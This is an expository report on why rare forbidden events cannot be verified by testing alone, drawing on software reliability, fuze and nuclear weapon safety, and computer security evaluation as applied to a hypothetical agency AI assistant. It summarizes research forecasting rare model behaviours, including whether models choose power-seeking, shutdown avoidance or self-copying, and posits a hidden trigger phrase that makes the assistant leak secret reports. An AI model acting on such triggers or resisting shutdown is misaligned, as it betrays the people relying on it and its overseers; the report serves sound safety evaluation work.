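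In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. These figures are for the most lenient version of the test, which ends at the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought the price of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

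They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. They took data from six programs and assumed, generously, that the early trend would continue all the way to the required level. Finding the last necessary fault would then take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because the common faults appear first and the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. They also mention a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

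Testing can take far less time for systems that act rarely and that testers can exercise quickly. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so an hour of flight gives it at least 36,000 chances to fail, while a device that acts once a month has far fewer. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They thought this too optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work per input and testers need time to judge the answers. The estimate is still encouraging for simple protective devices that only make occasional yes-or-no decisions.

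Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, used the zero-failure formula to find that autonomous vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

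That figure assumes the cars kill no one. If they do sometimes kill people, but 20 percent less often than human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take about 5 billion miles for an even chance of success and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock found that testing for more common outcomes would take far fewer miles, 3.9 million without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and recommended simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, but warned that some uncertainty would remain. Fleets have grown a great deal since, but they drive most of their miles carrying passengers, so much of this evidence arrives after release.

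Standards bodies have not fully resolved this problem. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard recognizes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection against an enemy tends to need sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs that protect against a system's own faults. Lowering the safety requirement is a reasonable trade and reduces the testing needed, but it means accepting a known rate of accidents.

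### Getting more from fewer trials

Engineers know how a system was designed before they test it, and a test with no violations should count for more if they already had good reasons to trust the system. Bayesian statistics accounts for this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the violation rate based on what is believed before the test, and updating it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach but found that it makes little difference. If observers begin with no opinion and watch a system run for some period without failure, they should give it only an even chance of running for the same period again. They would have to watch a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of running for a billion more. Strong prior beliefs can make up for a shorter test, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on those beliefs. In one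 of their examples, testers want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, so they essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before they begin.

A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, makes the prior easier to defend. Assessors state only the one or two beliefs they can justify and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose the agency is 90 percent confident, on the basis of the assistant's design, that it cannot produce a false citation at all. For the remaining 10 percent, the worst case is a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the limit that the agency wants to exclude, because a higher rate would be more likely to show up in the test. After n clean trials, the agency's confidence that the rate is below the limit is at least

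0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

Suppose an agency starts out 90 percent confident that a system never violates a prohibition, and the alternative is a violation rate of 1 in 1,000. It reaches 95 percent confidence after 747 clean trials, a quarter of the usual 2,995. The prior reduces the number of trials by a constant factor, but excluding a rate one-tenth as high still takes about ten times as many, so excluding 1 in a million would take about 747,000. With a weaker prior, the agency needs many more trials to exclude 1 in 1,000. It needs 2,943 if it starts at 50 percent and about 5,140 if it starts at 10 percent.

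It is hard to say what evidence would justify the 90 percent figure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no relevant faults, and they regret that nobody has collected the records needed to put a number on it. Their earlier paper gives a simple formula for a builder's track record. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A builder would need eight similar products, all known to be free of the fault, to justify 90 percent. For a language model on its own, perfection is implausible. The agency would have better grounds for assuming it if a separate program removed every citation missing from the catalog.

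Testers can also concentrate trials where violations are most likely, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose false citations occur only when an analyst asks about a report that the library has withdrawn, and that one query in 1,000 is of this kind. To show that the overall rate is below 1 in a million, testers need to show that the rate among these queries is below 1 in 1,000. This takes 2,995 queries about withdrawn reports instead of 3 million ordinary ones, but it works only if testers know where violations occur. If the assistant also fabricates citations when a question mixes two languages, this test would miss them.

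Stress testing has a similar weakness. An engineer who loads a beam well beyond its working limit learns something about how it behaves under normal loads, because more weight means more strain. Software has no general equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute its failures to specific and unobvious combinations of events, and regard stress testing as a way to find faults, with little value for estimating how often the remaining ones will appear. Searching directly for inputs that make a language model misbehave has the same problem. The search may find violations so contrived that no user would ever cause them, or it may miss ordinary ones because it covers the wrong inputs.

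### Forecasting from near misses

The zero-failure bound counts a clean trial the same way whether the system narrowly avoided a violation or came nowhere near one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take this difference into account in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a query was to produce a particular forbidden output, even if it didn't. The paper calls this the query's elicitation probability.

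The team, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the forbidden output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. Testers could therefore use 1,000 queries to predict that a larger number would produce the forbidden output, even if none of the 1,000 produced it in testing.

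Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

Their main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared it with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or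 a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one forbidden output across a whole deployment. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially risky, a situation the agency would face at 100,000 queries a day. A further experiment tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions, and they accept that a model's answers may not match its behavior in more open-ended work.

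Most of the experiments tracked one exact sentence or keyword, but a false citation can take countless forms. The agency would probably have to ask each question many times and count the false citations. The researchers tried this on a smaller scale, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. But at 100 answers per query, even 1,000 test queries would produce 100,000 answers to check.

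Like the zero-failure bound, the method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and the researchers didn't examine what happens when they differ. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test set, because they had no way to check the answer at larger scales. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, which may be right, but a fault that only one rare phrase triggers would not show up in the scores of other queries. The forecast is an estimate that depends on the pattern continuing, and it was published without error bars.

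The forecast may be more useful after a system enters service than before. Jones and colleagues suggest calculating the same scores on live queries, so that an operator could see the worst scores rising and act before the first violation. The forecast would also improve as live queries accumulated.

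## How do weapon safety programs handle events that must never happen?

By the zero-failure bound, it would take about 3 million staged accidents to show that a bomb has less than a one-in-a-million chance of detonating in an accident. The US military has set limits this strict since the 1960s. Instead of running that many tests, its engineers look for the routes by which the forbidden event could happen, block each one with something simple, and test the blocks. Redington (2024) told an audience of Army engineers and contractors in *Proving Fuze Safety* that safety "must be designed in".

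### Grading hazards and software

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets the general safety rules for defense equipment. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a version with changes from September 2023 as current. Engineers look for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, and place each in one of four severity categories. The worst category, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, and losses of $10 million or more. Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is, on a scale from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A grid combines severity and likelihood into a risk level.

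A catastrophic accident counts as at least a medium risk on this grid, however improbable it is. The only exception is a separate level, "eliminated", for events that can no longer happen. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard to that level. The standard therefore treats an event as literally impossible only when designers have removed the hazard itself, as when a flashlight contains no radio.

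If designers can't eliminate a hazard, they try other remedies in order of effectiveness. They first change the design to make the accident rarer or milder, then add protective devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. Programs should avoid relying on this last group alone when an accident could kill or maim. Expecting a Patriot crew to catch the software's misclassifications belongs to this last group.

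Software doesn't fit the grid, because engineers can't supply the probability. The Department of Defense calls estimating the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". Historical data can't help much, since most software is written for one application. Engineers instead ask how much control the software has:

- Category 1 software acts on dangerous hardware by itself, and no safeguard could reliably step in first.
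- Category 2 software also controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene.
- Category 3 software issues commands that something or someone else has to complete, with redundant protections against each hazard.
- Category 4 software only supplies information, and nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 5 software has no role in safety.

Severity and control determine the "level of rigor", the minimum work the program must do. If Category 1 software could kill someone, the program must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. For the same danger, Category 3 software doesn't require the code analysis, and Category 4 software doesn't require the code or design analysis. Designers therefore have a reason to add independent safeguards, which reduce the required analysis. If a program leaves out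 work required at the highest level, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

Whitford (2015), in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, shows how to turn a vague prohibition into specific requirements. Engineers take a function, such as "arm the warhead", and consider nine ways it could go wrong, including operating inadvertently and operating too early. They then write requirements to prevent or contain each failure. In one example, a missile launcher may process launch commands only after the weapon control system has put it in tactical mode. In another, the launcher needs an independent system that floods a missile's canister if the missile ignites but fails to leave. Testers can check both requirements far more easily than "the launcher shall not cause an accident". Whitford wants the tests to try to produce the causes of failure and defeat the safeguards,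 which is very different from running typical missions.

Level of rigor is a sensible substitute when the software's failure rate is unknown, but it measures only the effort put into finding dangerous faults. A team that completes every task still can't say how often the software will fail. The standard states only that the work increases confidence. The whole approach also depends on a complete list of hazards.

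This scheme would suit the intelligence agency's assistant poorly. The assistant only supplies information, which suggests Category 4. Whitford notes that this category covers only information whose failure would cause marginal or negligible harm, and at that severity the standard requires safety testing but no analysis. The agency could argue for a higher grade if analysts used the answers to choose targets. It would then have to analyze the design and perhaps the code, but a language model's behavior comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, which a reviewer can't read the way an engineer reads a launch routine.

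### Two locks on a fuze

A fuze must set off a munition's explosive at the right moment and at no other time. According to Redington, fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began requiring two independent signs of launch before a fuze could arm.

*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a Navy report, describes the usual mechanism for preventing accidental warhead explosions. A small, sensitive detonator produces a shock that passes through less sensitive explosives to the warhead. Until launch, a solid barrier separates the detonator from the other explosives, so the warhead stays intact even if the detonator fires by accident. The fuze arms when the barrier moves out of the way.

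Fuze engineers prohibit early arming as well as early explosion. In Fowler's account, a fuze that arms too early has failed even if nothing explodes. Early arming is much easier to check for than an explosion, because it happens first and leaves the hardware intact for inspection. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) reproduces a version of the numerical definition in which a fuze with a barrier counts as armed once the barrier would let the explosion through at least 0.5 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. Testers can hold a barrier partly open, fire detonators at it and count how often the explosion gets through.

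The fuze must have at least two safety features, each of which can prevent arming on its own. This report calls them interlocks, devices that block a hazardous action until stated conditions are met. Each interlock has to respond to a different part of the launch environment, and at least one generally has to detect something that happens after the weapon starts to move. Sustained acceleration is a good choice for a missile because dropping a crate produces only a brief jolt. Designers also prefer the fuze to sense the acceleration directly. In an invalid design from Lalbahadur's quiz, the missile's guidance processor sends the fuze a message confirming 10 g for eight seconds. A faulty processor could send that message while the missile was still in storage.

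*MIL-STD-1316E*, the Defense Department's safety standard for fuzes, sets the numerical limits. Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence, no more than one fuze in a million may arm or go off. The limit on early arming then relaxes to one in 10,000 until the munition leaves its launch tube, and to one in 1,000 until it is a safe distance from the people who fired it. Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017) lists a later revision as current, and Redington's 2024 briefing gives the same figures.

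The standard requires engineers to calculate the failure rate and verify it "to the extent practical by test and analysis". Fowler considers it impractical to verify a one-in-a-million rate directly. But if two interlocks are independent and each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. By the zero-failure bound, testing each interlock separately takes 2,995 clean trials, or about 6,000 in total, instead of 3 million trials of the whole fuze. Showing that the fuze works when it should takes even fewer trials. Fowler gives 99.5 percent at 90 percent confidence as a typical upper figure for reliability, which 460 straight successes would show.

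Engineers combine the interlocks with everything else that could go wrong in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to the forbidden event. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together and add the probabilities of failures that would each be enough, with a small correction for double-counting. Redington says the main purpose is to show that no single failure can arm the fuze. The probabilities come from conservative engineering judgment, handbooks and historical records, so the one-in-a-million figure is mostly a calculation. Review boards from the services then examine the calculation and insist on knowing exactly how the fuze works.

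Redington's treatment of software is simpler than assigning a level of rigor. Where a complicated software path leads to a simple physical gate, engineers can assume that the software always fails. If the gate alone keeps the total within the limit, they don't need to analyze the software. This approach is attractive for a component nobody fully understands, but it requires a gate that opens correctly without relying on the software.

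Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the interlocks fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 times, but one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then about 11 in a million, 11 times the limit, and a few thousand tests of each interlock would almost certainly not reveal the problem. In an example from Fowler, a fuze receives separate signals for missile power, intent to launch and first maneuver, but all three are steady voltages, so one stray 28-volt current could imitate more than one of them. Fowler also concedes that total independence is impossible, since even two mechanical locks usually share a housing.

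*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes plans to define failures with a common cause and to isolate safety features from the munition's other functions. Any software that could not be isolated would count as part of the fuze. The plans also included "subverted safety" tests, in which engineers deliberately defeat some safety features to see whether the rest still work.

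By 1999 the Navy had put more than 175,000 fuze safety devices of one family into service without a safety failure, which Fowler attributes largely to their use of launch acceleration. If each device counts as one trial, this record excludes only failure rates above about one in 58,000. The remaining evidence for a failure rate of one in a million has to come from the design.

Safety programs need a good list of failures, but Redington describes such lists as "never 100% inclusive". In 40 years of work, Redington has seen carefully analyzed systems fail in ways nobody had conceived of, mostly involving people. In one case, certified components failed because someone had marked them "pass".

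### Goldsboro and the limits of 1968

Crews kept the nuclear material outside the first atomic bombs until shortly before use, so a crash before then could not cause a nuclear detonation. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the material inside, which made weapons easier to maintain, quicker to use and suitable for missiles, where nobody could insert a core in flight. With the material always inside, preventing an accidental nuclear detonation depended on switches.

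*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Sandia National Laboratories engineer Weaver, describes the signals that safety switches in nuclear weapons relied on. Sandia integrates US nuclear weapons and is responsible for their overall safety. Many bombs had a "ready/safe" switch that a small motor turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. A crew member was supposed to send that signal deliberately, but a loose wire could supply the same voltage. Other devices responded to the acceleration or air pressure of a falling bomb, which are much the same whether the bomb is dropped on purpose or falls out of a broken aircraft.

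On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell freely and broke up on impact. The other came down under its parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote in a memo that the second bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Only the fourth, a low-voltage ready/safe switch still set to "safe", prevented what Jones called "a major catastrophe". Jones added that other bombs had flown with the same switch enabled because of short circuits or human error.

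Four independent mechanisms, each failing in one of every 1,000 accidents, would all fail together in about one in a trillion accidents. At Goldsboro, a single accident defeated three mechanisms, which shows that multiplying failure rates is a poor guide to risk when one event can affect several mechanisms at once.

Engineers had also assumed that damage would make a weapon harmless. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that they expected soldered joints to separate in a fire and short circuits to disable the bomb. Sandia's safety group tested these beliefs around 1970 and found several were false. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts could force switches closed. The group filled a "burned board room" with the results to persuade its managers and visiting defense officials.

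The numerical limits date from a letter of March 14, 1968, by Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces them. Before a weapon receives the signal that begins arming, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion per weapon lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
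- one in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.

In Wolfgang's summary, a detonation counts as nuclear if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. This threshold makes "no nuclear detonation" measurable, much as an exposure limit did for "no mercury".

Walske's letter also specified what the probabilities applied to. Weaver reports that agencies had disagreed about whether a probability covered one weapon or all of them, and one year or a lifetime. An earlier Defense Department study had proposed annual limits of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs, assuming the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. Some agencies had counted the low chance of an accident as part of the protection, but the 1968 limit for abnormal conditions requires engineers to assume that the accident has already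 happened.

The accident record can't show that weapons meet this limit. Donnell counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. If all 32 had been fair trials of the same design, they would rule out only detonation probabilities above about 9 percent per accident. Many were not fair trials, because the early bombs had no nuclear material in place.

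### From "shall not detonate" to claims about parts

The Defense Department also has four surety standards for nuclear weapon systems, which are stated in words. Donnell explains that they require "positive measures", meaning design features that prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident or after an unauthorized act. The standards still refer to the forbidden event, but they require specific features in the weapon that an inspector can look for.

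Sandia's method for providing them rests on three principles. Isolation means keeping energy that could cause a detonation away from the components that need it. Incompatibility means choosing arming signals and energy that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means making sure that the weapon breaks permanently before its isolation fails. Together they replace one prohibition with claims about four things:

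| Element | What engineers have to show | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier around the firing components | Too little outside energy gets through to cause a detonation | Measure leakage on sample hardware and model it |
| Strong link, a switch through the barrier | It stays closed to arming signals, even when damaged, until it receives one exact pattern | Send wrong patterns; heat, crush and shock samples |
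| Unique signal, the pattern that opens it | Nothing in or near the weapon produces the pattern by accident | Compare it with every known electrical source |
| Weak link, a part the weapon cannot work without | It fails permanently before the barrier or strong link does | Heat samples and compare failure points |

The unique signal corrects the fault in the old 28-volt switch by replacing a steady voltage, which is common in an aircraft, with a long, irregular pattern, which is not. If the pattern had 20 pulses of two kinds, for example, a random source would match it about once in a million attempts. The strong link also locks permanently after a wrong signal, so a damaged circuit can't make repeated attempts. Stray currents aren't random, so designers have to choose a pattern that doesn't resemble the steady or repeating signals that faults tend to produce. The weapon doesn't store the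 pattern, so the crew's equipment has to supply it when they deliberately arm the weapon.

No strong link survives every accident, since a fuel fire can eventually soften almost any lock. Weapons therefore also have a weak link, an essential component that designers might build around a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong link fails. Once this component has melted, it no longer matters whether the strong link holds. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel padlock in a fire, and calls the result a "thermal race" in which the weak link must fail first in every weapon. Melting points alone can't guarantee this, because a fire might heat the strong link first, so engineers also have to consider where each part sits and how quickly heat reaches it.

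Wolfgang works through two accidents. In the first, a live power line falls on a warhead and the damage disables its ordinary safety switch. Two strong links remain, each with a failure probability of no more than one in 1,000, and together they provide the required one-in-a-million protection. The second accident adds a fire. Nobody can predict how well the strong links will hold, but the weak link has melted and the warhead can't work. Wolfgang therefore credits the weak link with the full one-in-a-million protection. This figure depends on the physics of melting and on the heat having reached the weak link, rather than on multiplying the failure probabilities of two tested devices.

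A major advantage of this approach is that engineers don't need a complete list of possible accidents. Donnell says the design has to be safe whether or not the engineers considered the particular scenario. They claim that the weapon will stop working before its isolation fails, rather than making a claim about every accident. They can then study how heat, impact and electricity affect the weapon without predicting specific accidents.

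Designers need to know the physical paths to a detonation, including those that bypass the firing circuit. A bullet or a crash, for example, could set off the conventional explosive directly. Walske therefore imposed a separate requirement that an explosion starting at a single point have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation. An accident might also set off the explosive at several points. Donnell wrote in 2011 that designers had to evaluate this possibility, but that there were no design requirements for it in abnormal conditions.

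Each added interlock is also one more part that can stop the weapon from working when its owners want it to. The Army resisted an extra switch on its missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason. Weaver reports that in 1990, more than 20 years after Sandia proposed the new designs, only half the weapons in the stockpile had them.

### Can anyone believe one in a million?

Sandia's engineers agree with critics that testing cannot show that a weapon meets these numbers. Donnell writes that "it is impossible to test-in safety" because realistic tests destroy expensive hardware, the facilities to reproduce some accidents don't exist, and no number of tests would cover the uncertainty about what an accident might involve. Wolfgang calls one in a million "almost impossible to verify" for a single system because the testing would take far more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons.

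The engineers reply that they don't infer the number from a count of accidents. They test each device to an achievable level, check their computer models with physical tests, and choose parts whose behavior follows from basic properties such as melting point. Weaver argues that because these parts are passive and fail safely, designers can understand how a weapon will behave in an accident without knowing its details. Weaver therefore concludes that a properly built weapon meets both Walske limits in any kind of accident.

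This reply is more convincing about the mechanism than about the number. The claim that wax melts before steel is much easier to believe than any figure that comes from counting fires. "One in a million" still depends on multiplying failure rates, and Weaver acknowledges that independence between failures becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. Donnell admits that some aspects of a design never reach the perfection that "assured safety" implies. Weaver also points out that engineers in the 1950s thought their weapons were safe and learned otherwise when they began burning circuit boards. The number is best read as a design rule that requires at least two well-tested barriers with no known way to fail together.

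Sandia's method works because a nuclear weapon is very hard to set off. The right energy has to reach particular components in the right form, and there are few ways in, so engineers can put a barrier around those components and a lock on each entrance. A fuze has a similar bottleneck at its barrier, and a missile launcher has one at the circuit that ignites the motor. The assistant's false citations also have a bottleneck, in the references, which a program could check. Misleading answers have no such bottleneck, because they use the same words and reach the analyst by the same route as helpful ones.

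## How do security evaluators test prohibitions against an attacker?

Fuzes and strong links protect mainly against accidents, whereas a computer that holds secrets must be protected against people who deliberately look for the weakest part of its design. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described the aim of computer security as preventing all unauthorized use, and called this "a negative kind of requirement". They thought it was hard to prove that a system met this requirement, because the proof would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat.

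For example, an evaluator might ask whether a user named O'Hara could get access to file X in any way. Checking that O'Hara isn't on the file's list of permitted users is only the first step, because O'Hara might be able to change the list, or change who is allowed to change it, and so on.

Ordinary use provides little evidence of whether a prohibition holds. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that mistakes that open an unwanted path go unnoticed because normal users rarely try improper paths. They therefore advise designers to list who may have access instead of who may not. A mistake in a list of permitted users usually locks out someone who then complains, while a mistake in a list of banned users lets in someone who has no reason to report it.

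### When someone chooses the inputs

Suppose the intelligence agency adds a rule that its assistant shall not show secret reports to analysts without clearance. The assistant has a fault that makes it show them whenever a question contains one odd sequence of six words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random sequence would match about once in 10^24 attempts. Testers could run 3 million typical queries without a violation and conclude that the violation rate is below one in a million. They would be right, but the figure would stop being useful as soon as someone learned the phrase, because that person could get secret reports every time and tell others how.

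The zero-failure bound doesn't hold against an attacker, because it assumes that test inputs resemble real ones, and an attacker chooses inputs because they are unusual. Multiplying the failure rates of two locks doesn't work either, because a burglar who has learned to open both gets through every time. A second lock still makes the attacker do more work, and Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough.

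Effort is therefore a more useful measure than frequency. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the "work factor", which compares the effort needed to get past a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. There are 456,976 (26^4) possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing one every ten seconds would need 53 days to try them all, while a program making a million attempts per second would need less than half a second. But they warn that the work factor applies only imperfectly to computers. An evaluator can calculate how long it takes to try every password, but not how long it takes to find an unknown programming mistake that bypasses the password.

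### Breaking in and patching

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel for a plan. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost about $100 million a year, through measures such as separate machines and extra clearances.

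"Tiger teams" had already been trying to break into such systems, and every known team had succeeded. The panel's main objection to this method was that if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result would depend on how good the team was.

Anderson also estimated what different remedies would cost, and what an attacker would then have to spend:

| Remedy | Cost per system | Cost to break in |
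|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite parts of the system | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000 or more |
| Redesign and rebuild | $10 million | "blocked" |

By these figures, half a million dollars of repairs would raise the attacker's costs by $5,000. A real case supported the panel's pessimism. After a successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of one large system made more than 250 changes to it. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years, but a second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work. "Blocked" has much weaker support, because the secure system in the last row was still only a plan.

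A calculation shows why repairs help so little. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its owner repairs 900 of them. An attacker who had independently found five of the original flaws would have a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five still worked. Real flaws differ in how easy they are to find, which helps the owner, because both sides tend to find the easy ones first. But repairs can add new flaws, and Anderson's $8,000 estimate assumes that they don't.

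More than 20 years later, *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) called "penetrate and patch" an unending task in most cases. After breaking into a major time-sharing system, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues described penetration testing in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* as a cost-effective tool for improving systems until better designs were available. The two views are compatible, because a method can find many flaws worth fixing and still be unable to show that none remain.

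Anderson's panel wanted to put all security decisions in one place. A "reference monitor" would check every attempt a program made to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The panel required that nobody could tamper with the monitor, that no program could go around it, and that it was small enough for engineers to analyze and test completely. One Honeywell operating system failed the last requirement because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

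This solution is much like the barrier in a nuclear weapon. It replaces a claim about everything a user might try with a claim about one small mechanism, and engineers later proved some mechanisms of this kind correct. Anderson notes that the monitor still relies on correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The panel also worried about "trap doors", secret ways in that a dishonest programmer might leave in the software.

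### Grading the design

The Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a grading scheme in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. The book requires every system to have an explicit security policy. One of its sample rules is a prohibition that probably violates INCOSE's guide: "No person lacking proper personnel security clearance shall obtain access to classified information."

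The scheme has four divisions, ranging from D, for systems that failed to qualify for a higher division, up to A. In division C and the lower part of B, confidence in a system comes mostly from testing its security features. Above that, it comes more from the structure of the design and from increasingly rigorous analysis. A division C design therefore couldn't reach division A by surviving more attacks.

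Even after a product received a grade, an official had to approve each system for its particular setting before anyone could use it. This makes sense because the same computer faces very different attackers in a locked room and on an open network.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme that later replaced the Orange Book, also grades evidence. Its seven assurance levels run from basic testing to mathematical verification of the design. Evaluators also try to break in, and they rate attacks by the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge required, so a certificate can specify the strength of attacker it covers. An assurance level, like the level of rigor for weapon software, reflects the work done and doesn't measure the flaws that remain.

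### What a failed attack shows

Organizations now often use the name "red team" for people who attack a system with its owner's permission. If a red team gets in, it has shown without any need for statistics that this version of the system can violate the prohibition. If it fails, its attempt gives some evidence of how much effort an attacker would need.

Evaluators can adapt the zero-failure bound to measure this. Suppose a team with certain skills and tools would need an average time M to find its first way in, and is equally likely to succeed in every hour of searching. The chance that it finds nothing in time t is e^(−t/M), which falls to 5 percent when t is about 3M. A search of length t that finds nothing therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, any M shorter than about t/3. If a red team attacks the agency's assistant for six weeks without success, the agency can conclude with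 the same confidence that a similar team would need at least about two weeks on average.

This is probably too generous, because teams try their best ideas first and the later weeks add less. It also applies only to similar teams. A foreign intelligence service might have more people, better tools or a copy of the software.

Evaluators can infer almost nothing from the result about the number of flaws. One system might have a single flaw that would take a team a year on average to find, and another might have 50 flaws that would take 50 years each. A team can expect to break into either one in about a year, so a six-week test can't distinguish them. But after one repair, the first system is secure, while the second still has 49 flaws and is barely harder to break into.

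Knowing the attacker's likely cost is still useful, because an owner may reasonably accept a system that costs $1 million to break into if the secrets it holds are worth much less. But that estimate is the cost of finding a flaw for the first time. Once someone publishes or sells the method, the next attacker may pay very little.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

Many security rules are safety properties, so one bad run is enough to show a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. A tester with a complete record of one run can see whether it broke this rule. But some leaks don't show up in the record of any single run, even a complete one.

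Suppose a computer on a military base knows whether a secret operation will take place tonight. A clerk without clearance asks it what time the dining hall closes. The table shows how two possible systems would answer.

| Operation tonight? | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 8 p.m. | 8 p.m. |
| Yes | 8 p.m. | 10 p.m. |

System 2 leaks the secret, because a clerk who knows the pattern can tell from the closing time whether there is an operation. But neither of its answers mentions the operation, and both are true. On a night without an operation, the two systems behave identically, so a record of that night can't show which one the base has. A late closing time isn't a violation in itself, because a third system that answered "10 p.m." every night would leak nothing.

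Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this kind of requirement a precise form in 1982 and called it noninterference. As *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) explains it, whatever a user with high clearance does, a user with low clearance must see exactly what they would have seen without those actions. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) gives a simple version that compares two runs, t and t′:

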